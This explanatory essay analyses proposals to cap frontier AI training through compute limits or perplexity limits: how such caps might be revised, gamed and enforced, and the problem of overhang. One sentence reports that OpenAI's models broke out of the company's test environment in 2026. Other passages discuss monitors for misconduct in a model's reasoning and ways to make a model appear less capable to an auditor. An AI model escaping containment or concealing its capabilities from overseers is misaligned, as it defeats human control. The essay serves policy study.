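A cap frozen at the largest run of 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would have had even less effect. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases considerably less. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a post on backslashN's thread that cites a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. So at least some of the best models in the world at their release used less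 than a fifth of the compute that cap would have permitted.

Fable and Mythos may have taken more compute to train. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would still fit under a cap set at Grok 4's level. Greenblatt's speculative estimate for the first Mythos model is 10^27 FLOP, which would exceed that cap.

| Cap frozen at | Later models allowed | Later models blocked | Not known |
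|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4.5, Grok-3, Grok 4 | The Claude models of 2026 |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | Most Claude models of 2026 | None for certain | Fable, Mythos, GPT-6 Astra |

Whether some of these models exceed the cap could depend on how officials count operations. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 learned partly from the pretrained version of Mythos 5. If so, a rule like Aguirre's, which also counts the operations used to train any larger model that helped produce the data, might put Opus 4.8 over a limit that its own training run does not reach.

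凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. If so, a cap at that level would hardly restrain the leading companies. Outsiders cannot check the claim, but it is consistent with Anthropic's policy position. The company has been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for legal duties from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

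### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method helps equally at every size of run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training modern transformers and LSTMs, the standard design for text before the transformer, at a range of small sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

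Most of that gain came from the transformer and from a correction, known as Chinchilla, to how developers divided compute between a larger model and more training text. The other improvements studied contributed very little.

A fixed cap may slow algorithmic progress, which would strengthen the case for it. Part of the measured progress may have come from companies applying a few good methods at ever larger sizes, and a cap would stop the growth in size. At a scale of 10^23 FLOP, the experiments imply an average gain of only 2.23 times a year. Effective compute under the cap would then take almost three years to grow tenfold, and longer if nobody found another change as important as the transformer.

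The evidence for this is thin. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for 10^23 extend the trend by five powers of ten. The figures also leave out gains from better data and post-training. If the finding is right, it weakens the case for a high cap, because a cap of 10^26 FLOP permits the largest runs, where good methods save the most compute. Ho and colleagues also thought that efficiency might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, though they had too little data to test it.

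Better data may explain more of the recent progress than scale does. If training efficiency had improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs do not look that different. The training text did change, from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often artificial material. Ho thinks better data is the likelier reason capabilities kept improving over the year to February 2026, when training compute grew little. The Claude models below 10^26 FLOP also suggest that progress at the frontier no longer requires larger runs.

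The best evidence for slower progress comes from a much larger set of models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions, released between 2022 and 2026, to estimate the highest score that developers typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the old limits still described the new models with an error below 2%, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising.

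Better algorithms may not improve every ability sixfold a year. Benchmarks can hide some gains, though, because a test that good models nearly master leaves little room for later ones to score higher. A fixed cap might contain some dangerous abilities for years while others grow quickly beneath it. Cyberattack might be one of the faster-growing abilities because a computer can check the results, as in mathematics.

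### Compute for experiments

Researchers need compute to find better methods because they have to test ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the finished runs are now relatively small. A treaty that left companies with less compute for experiments would probably slow algorithmic progress and so keep a fixed cap effective for longer.

A cap on single runs doesn't by itself slow the discovery of better algorithms, because a company that may not carry out a larger run can still use its chips for thousands of smaller experiments. If final training runs had taken a fifth of its research compute and the company moved all of that to experiments, its experimental compute would rise by 25%. In the simple model in which research labour and experiments matter equally, discovery would speed up by about 12%.

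If governments cut experimental compute by 90%, then under the same model, discoveries would come at about 32% of the former rate. A g of 3 would fall to about 1.4 (3^0.32), and a g of 6 to about 1.8. Slowing progress this much would require a deep cut, and a tenfold increase in research labour would completely cancel the effect. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI may already be adding labour on roughly that scale.

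### A cap that falls each year

The simplest remedy is to have the treaty lower the cap every year, dividing it by an agreed g, the factor by which better algorithms multiply effective compute each year. Companies would know the limits in advance, and officials would not have to argue over each new method. The main problem is choosing g. If the schedule assumes 3 and the true figure is 6, effective compute at the cap still doubles every year and is 32 times higher after five years. If the schedule assumes 6 and the true figure is 3, it halves every year.

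A cautious government would prefer the faster schedule, because a cap that is too high could do far more harm than one that is too low, but the limits soon become severe. At g = 6, a cap of 10^26 FLOP falls to 1.3 × 10^22 in five years, about 4% of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. By then the treaty would forbid work that many universities can afford. If g was really 3, most of that work would have been forbidden unnecessarily.

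Average rates also hide sudden improvements. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A schedule based on the average would lower the cap too slowly in the year of such a discovery, when the cap would matter most.

Enforcement gets harder as the cap falls. A site with 1,000 H100 chips, small enough to avoid detection by satellite, could perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in a year at 40% of full speed. About 23 months from now if g is 3, or 14 months if g is 6, that would be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if progress continued unabated, for example once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Lowering the cap can postpone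 that point, but preventing it requires reducing g.

### Approved methods

A treaty could instead freeze the methods, as MIRI's draft does for monitored runs, with inspectors checking that developers have not added anything new. A safety finding would then stay valid longer, because a new run at the cap would closely resemble the one testers examined. An unfamiliar algorithm would also suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

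Data would be the hardest part to control. If Ho is right that most of the recent gains came from better training text, a developer who used only approved algorithms could still improve a model considerably by filtering its data or having another model write more of it. Inspectors would need rules for the text as well as the code, and would have to read what companies regard as their most valuable secrets. A strict list of approved algorithms would also delay changes that make models safer or cheaper to run. Someone would have to judge, for every exception, whether the change also made models more capable.

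Runs too small for inspection are another gap. MIRI's draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP, so a developer could test a forbidden method at that scale without an inspector seeing it. If the method worked, the developer could secretly use it in larger runs. The list of forbidden methods therefore depends on some control over research itself.

### Restrictions on research

MIRI does propose such a control. Scher and colleagues argue that AI improves through both computing power and better algorithms, so that limiting one still leaves the other. They give three reasons why continued research would undermine their treaty:

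- Steady progress: at 3 times a year, the size of chip cluster that inspectors have to monitor also shrinks threefold each year, and eventually includes consumer computers.
- Sudden jumps: another discovery like the transformer could come with little warning.
- Other kinds of AI: a system that did not rely on today's methods might need far less compute, and a training cap would not stop it.

MIRI would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, they could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a fifth of MIRI's cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), then in about 18 months the owner of 16 chips could start a year-long run that secretly matches a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today. At g = 6, this would be possible in about 11 months.

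Restricting research has considerable drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They would exempt work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but they expect the ban to be fairly broad within AI. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and rely on intelligence services, all of which an authoritarian government could abuse. However, governments already restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and MIRI thinks unchecked superintelligence would concentrate power far more than its draft treaty would.

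Scher and colleagues think that verification is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. If AI models do much of the research, a small group with enough chips could do what once took a large laboratory, and interviews would reach only the few people in charge. They also warn in the draft that AI capable of automating its own development could find algorithms efficient enough to offset limits on hardware. Governments would therefore also have to monitor how people use existing models.

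Another approach would limit the compute that companies devote to research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log how they use their chips and publish the totals, and that auditors check the records. In their example, the share spent on improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Limiting research compute this way is much less intrusive than forbidding people to pursue an idea.

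In the same simple model of discovery, with research labour unchanged, cutting the share of compute from 66% to 20% would lower a g of 6 to about 2.7 and a g of 3 to about 1.8. For the effect to last, a treaty would need to limit the absolute amount of compute, not only the share. At the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*, total compute rises almost fourfold a year, so after about eleven months 20% of the total would be more compute than 66% was at the time of the cut.

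A rule restricting capabilities research would also need to define it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) accepts that the boundary is too fuzzy to draw exactly. It favors counting some harmless work as capabilities research over letting companies relabel actual capabilities research. It also treats activities that use very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable if important discoveries take large experiments, as the results on scale suggest. But if MIRI is right that an entirely different method could work with little compute, the research that matters most might be treated as negligible.

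## How such a cap could be revised

If the cap is set at C, the largest training run observed to be safe, it bans the larger runs that could provide evidence for raising it. Even after fifty years and thousands of harmless models trained at the limit, governments would have no more direct evidence about a run of 2C than when the treaty began. A model below the cap may still turn out to be dangerous, so the rule, applied strictly, allows the cap to be lowered but never raised.

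If present fears prove exaggerated, a cap that cannot rise would deprive people of useful AI for no reason, and governments that see no lawful way to raise it may leave the agreement. People who want a very long halt may not mind such a cap, but even MIRI's draft treaty, which allows for a halt of decades, would end its restrictions once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous.

### Ways to learn about larger runs

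The most direct way to revise the cap is to let an international body supervise a few runs slightly above C. A clause in MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, could permit this. It lets the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities it considers safe, including runs above the cap. For ordinary monitored runs, the draft requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body can also ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities.

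The same rules would suit a test run. Testers could stop to examine the model each time its training compute grows by 10%, which would take them from C to 1.95C in seven steps. At each stop they would need to finish training a copy, because a partly trained model is usually weaker than a finished one trained with the same compute.

A supervised run above the cap creates the kind of model that the cap exists to prevent. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of the company's own test environment, so the supervisors would need better isolation than a leading developer managed. The host country might also copy the model. One harmless run is a single trial and proves almost nothing by itself, so its value would come from tests on the model.

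Better tests of existing models avoid these dangers. MIRI's draft lets the technical body test any model that developers train under the treaty and use the results to revise the limits. The body would also track new prompting methods, which can make an old model perform much better. If models trained at C fail at every hard step of a biological attack, even when testers give them the best tools and large budgets, a run 10% larger would probably be safe too. If the models nearly succeed, the cap should fall. Such tests can justify a small rise, but they become less informative as the proposed run gets larger.

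Advances in alignment or interpretability could change what governments need to know. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals people intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside models. If inspectors could verify a model's goals, they might accept a model that could cause a catastrophe but would not try to. Researchers can develop such methods on models below the cap. But a method that works at C may fail at 10C, and nobody could check this without training the larger model. Alignment also does little against misuse, because an obedient model may help whoever controls it.

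It is uncertain how much a cap would slow alignment research. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists the usefulness of powerful models for this research as an open question. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments should count on AI to do it, because early human-level systems might be unable to solve the alignment problem, and people might be unable to trust the systems that could.

### Agreed conditions for lifting the cap

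A treaty could instead state in advance what would have to be true before the cap rises. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting their restrictions:

- The field of alignment research has spent years successfully solving relevant problems.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models.
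- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

Conditions for raising the cap could include expert agreement and a good track record, and world leaders might add others on unemployment, concentration of power or relations between states. All of these can be checked without a run above the cap, so raising it wouldn't depend on evidence from runs it prohibits. But someone has to judge whether experts agree and whether the track record is good enough, and governments that want larger models will judge generously.

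The AI policy commentator Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that even if resuming development were safe, nobody knows how to get strong evidence of that, and researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If this is right, people who judged the evidence honestly would keep the cap in place indefinitely.

MIRI's conditions are for ending a ban on superintelligence, and demanding all of them before a run of 1.1C would be excessive. A treaty could require less for a small step. For example, it could set a standard that negotiators can check, such as requiring independent testers to find 95% of the harmless stand-in skills that another team had hidden in trial models.

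### Doubling after a clean period

A simpler rule would double the cap whenever a fixed period passes without a bad result. After n clean periods, the limit is:

cap = C × 2^n

The table starts from the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and counts only completed periods.

| Period between doublings | Cap after 5 years (FLOP) | Cap after 10 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 × 10^28 | 4.0 × 10^31 |
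| 1 year | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.9 × 10^28 |
| 2 years | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 3 years | 7.6 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |

If the cap doubled every year, the fourth doubling would take it past the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Effective compute would rise much faster than the cap because algorithms also improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute at the cap would grow sixfold a year, compared with about elevenfold without a treaty at the growth rates in *From AGI to ASI*. Ten years of ordinary growth would then take about thirteen and a half years, so the cap would slow AI by only about a quarter.

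The evidence behind each step would also be weak. At fifteen incident-free runs a year, it would take about twenty years to lower the 95% upper bound on the risk per model to 1%. Doubling the cap every year would therefore depend almost entirely on tests.

Suppose each doubling has a 10% chance of being the first to produce a catastrophic capability, and the tests detect such a capability 80% of the time. Over ten doublings, there is a 35% chance that no such capability appears, a 52% chance that one appears and testers catch it, and a 13% chance that one appears and testers miss it the first time.

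Each doubling has a 2% chance of a miss (10% × 20%). If a miss led to an attack that killed ten million people, each doubling would kill 200,000 people on average. The larger models would have to do at least enough good to outweigh those deaths for the doubling to be justified. The toll could also be much higher, because every member state could legally train such models until someone noticed the danger. Governments could then lower the cap again, but they could not recall models whose weights were already public.

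Some dangers also take longer to appear than the rule allows. If an attacker needs three years to turn a model's advice into a weapon, a rule that doubles the cap every year will have raised it eightfold before the attack happens.

Raising the cap in smaller steps helps, provided that the tests improve or at least vary. Four increases of 19% roughly double the cap, and they give testers four chances to notice a danger before runs get twice as large. If each round of tests has a 20% chance of missing the danger, the chance that all four miss it is 0.16% when the misses are independent, but still 20% when the same blind spot causes every miss. A sensible version of the rule would also start each step with one supervised run, and let everyone else train at the new size only after testers had examined that model.

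### Who would decide

MIRI's draft gives the most detailed account of how such a cap could be revised. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor AI, test models and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would oversee it. The Council would appoint the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them. The Council would make its own decisions by consensus, and either member could veto a decision of the technical body.

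The Director-General could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so either country could end it. Every three years the Council would hold a conference, open to all member states, to review the whole agreement. Other states could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

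Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. This seems right about raising the cap, since a country whose companies were behind would have good reason to veto a rise that helped its rival. Even after a rise, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run.

The same vetoes also make it hard to lower the cap. If the technical body found that models at the limit were dangerous, a country with a commercial lead could restore the old cap by waiting thirty days for the emergency order to lapse. Large training runs can last for months, so a company could pause its run and resume it after the order ended. AI would keep advancing during a deadlock, because algorithms would improve even if the cap stayed the same.

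A better rule would keep an emergency reduction in force until both countries agreed to end it, while still requiring their consent in advance for every increase. However, a mistaken or politically motivated reduction could then last for years. The Council could limit that risk by requiring the technical body to publish its evidence, or at least to show it to both governments.

Either country could also leave after twelve months' notice, but the draft would require it to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable first. It is doubtful that a great power would comply, and MIRI acknowledges that similar barriers did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

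### Limiting measured capability instead of compute

Some researchers would replace the compute cap with limits on what models can do. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss ways to slow AI development in the United States, most of which could also work internationally. A government could combine many benchmarks into one score, keep some of them private to make cheating harder, and tighten its rules when the score rises too fast. It could also limit how capable the models used for AI research can be. Their best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, so the limit would rise automatically as newer models reached that age. People would also have nine months to study each model before companies used it to help build the next.

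Lifland and colleagues think limiting risk itself would be ideal, if governments could do it well. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A 1% monthly risk compounds to about 11% a year. Companies could train larger models when they had a strong safety case, so in principle the system would avoid the evidence trap. But it relies on subjective judgments, and Lifland and colleagues accept that this leaves it more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government.

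A weakness of most capability limits is that testers can apply them only after training. Pretraining loss is a partial exception, because developers can forecast it before a run starts.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using that measure as a shared limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a model to predict text is the source of most of its intelligence, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track. The two usual measures are:

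loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured the score on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that OpenAI's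 loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, compared with 0.022 before 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier one.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The suggested milestone is a successor to the systems that look for misconduct in a model's written reasoning, because Pachocki expects those systems to become less reliable. Developers would then agree on another limit and milestone. Unlike an anchored cap, this plan makes permission to go further depend on progress in monitoring. Researchers can make that progress with existing models, so the evidence trap is less severe. Several OpenAI employees said afterwards that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

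### Four weaknesses that Pachocki names

Larsen and colleagues, who write for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, list the weaknesses that Pachocki concedes.

**Comparison between companies.** Companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 98.8, a model that divides it into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 170 has a loss of 0.58. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this. The companies also measure loss on their own private code, but Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily prepare a shared set of text. It would have to keep the text secret, because a model that had trained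 on it would predict it too well.

No one can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help with a bioweapon. In response to OpenAI's graph, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Models can become much more capable with little change in pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but very different abilities. Mowshowitz points out that even GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

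Text is always partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss (its prediction error) cannot fall to zero, but nobody knows how low it can go. Negotiators therefore cannot tell how much more dangerous the best possible models could be than today's.

Larsen and colleagues see the lack of practical tests and the unknown floor mainly as problems for deciding when to slow down. Neither worries them much, because they think the case for slowing down now is already clear. Both problems are more serious for an anchored cap, because its level has to be based on evidence about danger.

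### Objections from Anthropic and others

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses reinforcement learning and developers can game it. Kaplan also argues that developers barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be a more dangerous path.

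Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence of how much progress would escape a perplexity limit. It studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a limit pushed all the effort into post-training. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a fixed compute cap would also have left a little over half of recent progress. The two figures come from different models and scales, but they give no reason to expect a perplexity limit to be much stricter than a compute cap.

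Gaming looks like a serious problem, since a developer near the limit would want its model to seem worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could use a less obvious method, such as altering a model to give 10% of its probability to nonsense tokens. This adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.66 would score 0.765. The developer could then block the nonsense tokens to recover the original model.

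To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Some cases might be unclear even then, for example if a company had changed its training objective for legitimate reasons. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on balance, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating and could improve the standard over time. They consider the limit incomplete without post-training, but not harmful, because companies could add further limits later. They want an independent judge, which Pachocki's essay does not specify. Kaplan also favours placing outside evaluators inside companies.

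### What a perplexity limit would repair

Limiting a model's loss instead of its training compute would fix one large defect in the cap, though most of the other difficulties would remain. When a developer finds better data or a better network design, the loss falls and the model comes closer to the limit, even if its training compute stays the same. Governments would therefore not need to guess the yearly rate of algorithmic progress or decide how to count the compute of a larger "teacher" model.

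| Problem | Compute cap | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better data and pretraining methods | Models improve under the cap | The limit covers these gains |
| Reinforcement learning | The cap can count its compute | Not covered |
| Better tools and longer use | Not covered | Not covered |
| Unknown danger level | Remains | Remains |
| No safe record beyond the limit | Remains | Remains, unless a milestone replaces the record |
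| Secret violations | Chips and data centres give physical evidence | Inspectors need access to the model |

A perplexity limit restricts reinforcement learning less than a compute cap that includes post-training does. The two could work together: the perplexity limit would restrict gains in pretraining, and the compute cap would restrict how much reinforcement learning a developer could add. An international treaty would still need to track chips, because satellites can find data centres but cannot measure a model's loss.

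### Overhang

Any of these limits may only postpone progress by creating an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up under a restriction and allows a rapid jump when the restriction ends. Under a compute cap, companies can keep buying chips and improving their methods. If the largest run would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, a company released from the cap after three years might attempt a run 64 times larger, without anyone having observed the sizes in between.

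AI Impacts argues that such a jump requires that the limit end suddenly or that developers evade it, and that they can then catch up with where they would have been. Full catch-up is unlikely, partly because a team will do better on a run of 10^28 FLOP if it did one of 10^27 a year earlier. More capable AI also speeds up research, earns money for the next model and attracts talented staff, and a cap weakens all of these effects. AI Impacts concludes that the result would fall somewhere between full catch-up and a return to the old rate of growth.

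Suppose that AI advances one level a year and becomes dangerous at level 4. A cap holds it at level 1 for three years, and developers then advance three levels a year until they catch up. They reach level 4 in year 5 instead of year 4, so three years of restriction delay dangerous AI by only one year. They also go from level 3 to level 4 in four months instead of a year. This shortens the period when AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable for safety work, because models are close to dangerous and researchers can see what they look like.

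Companies can also add to the problem by discovering better algorithms during the pause and saving them for later. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this concern about a limit on pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal or leak the unused methods, which would help developers outside the agreement. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. Their analysis suggests that slightly less unused progress builds up under a perplexity limit than under a full freeze on capability, because post-training continues.

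Larsen and colleagues do not regard overhang as a decisive objection. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some. For example, under the compute-reallocation plan from Dean and Larsen, companies could move their chips back to capabilities research when the rules ended. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. In the example, the additional year could be well worth having if governments used it to secure model weights and researchers used it to build better monitors. If they did nothing, the faster approach to level 4 would probably leave them worse off. The jump may never happen if the limit lasts or governments lift it gradually.

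AI Impacts therefore advises governments to plan what will follow a ceiling, and prefers one that rises gradually to one that expires. In the same example, raising the cap by one level a year after the three-year hold would delay level 4 until year 7 and leave a full year for the last step. But governments need a reason for each increase, and an anchored cap does not provide one. The longer they wait for evidence that the cap itself keeps anyone from gathering, the larger the jump will be if the treaty collapses. They would do better to agree on the tests and supervised runs for the first increase before the treaty takes effect.
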